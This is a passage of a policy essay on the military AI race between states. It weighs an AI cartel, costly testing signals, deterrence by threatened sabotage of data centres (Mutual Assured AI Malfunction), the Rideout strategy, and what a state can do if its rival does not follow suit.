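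Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on and jointly enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. In Kreps and colleagues, the editors comment that the proposal replaces a technical problem with a political one.

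A cartel could help inspectors find military AI, but finding a system does not show that anyone has tested it well. Members would have to make testing part of the safety protocols, and they would still have to prove that they had done it properly. The Pentagon is also moving in the opposite direction by adopting commercial models within weeks of their release. The cartel would do little about the race unless both the United States and China joined.

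The costly signals that Scharre suggested, such as building test facilities, avoid much of this problem because they reveal how a state organises its testing rather than the test results. Satellite images can show a large test range and how often an army uses it. A government can also publish the size of its test office and whether the office has the power to stop a programme. Rivals can also see when a state cuts back its testing capacity, as with Hegseth's public decision to halve the Pentagon's test office.

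Contributors to the collection disagree about whether a quick race would be safer than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage expects speed to make states and companies cut corners. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues, news that a race is close can make both sides less careful, so openness alone may not make a race safer.

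### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of the trust that other proposals need, so it requires no treaty or proof of anyone's test results. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

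To stop a rival's bid for dominance by attacking it, each state must first recognise the bid, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like any other. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises 90 per cent of real bids but mistakes 10 per cent of ordinary projects for bids. Only about a third of its alarms will be correct, so a state that acted on all of them would mostly attack harmless projects.

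Covert sabotage could also produce the unready systems that worry critics of racing. A state may corrupt its rival's training data to stop a project, but the rival may not notice and may field the damaged model. The saboteur would then face an enemy whose weapons fail in ways that neither side understands. Karl Mueller, one of the two creators of the Rideout strategy, points out in the RAND and Perry World House collection that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, which weakens deterrence against sabotage.

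Deterrence by sabotage and the Rideout strategy conflict over whether data centres should be vulnerable. The threat of sabotage restrains a state only while attacks on its projects would work. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect the AI industry so that rivals have less reason to attack it. If both the United States and China followed their advice, a bid for dominance would be harder to stop, but a false alarm would be less likely to lead to a successful attack.

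In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND researcher, prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war. Root (2026), also at RAND, used a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to work out what states are most likely to do on the way to AGI. He then added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misalignment, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread. Such cooperation would depend on leaders believing in those dangers, as does the choice to pause in the earlier models.

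Even a credible threat would not affect most military AI, because no state is likely to bomb a data centre over a rival's shortened drone tests.

### Acting alone

The table shows how far each measure works if a rival does not adopt it.

| Measure | Effect if only one state adopts it |
|---|---|
| Faster testing | Works fully, since the state learns as much in less time |
| Staged release and monitoring | Works, but the riskiest uses may arrive later than the rival's |
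| Resilience | Works unless the rival's breakthrough is sudden and overwhelming |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Prevents a launch by the state's own machines, not by the rival's |
| Incident rules and warnings | Works partly; the rival gets warnings but may send none |
| AI cartel | Fails, because it needs the rival as a member |
| Threat of sabotage | One state can make the threat, but its rival may respond with its own |

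A state that tests carefully on its own is still exposed to its rival's accidents. It can reduce that danger by sharing safety methods without asking for anything in return, as Danzig recommended. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the American practice of putting electronic locks on nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do the same. The locks made the weapons safer without making them more powerful. Methods for testing AI are riskier to share because they may also help a rival build better weapons.
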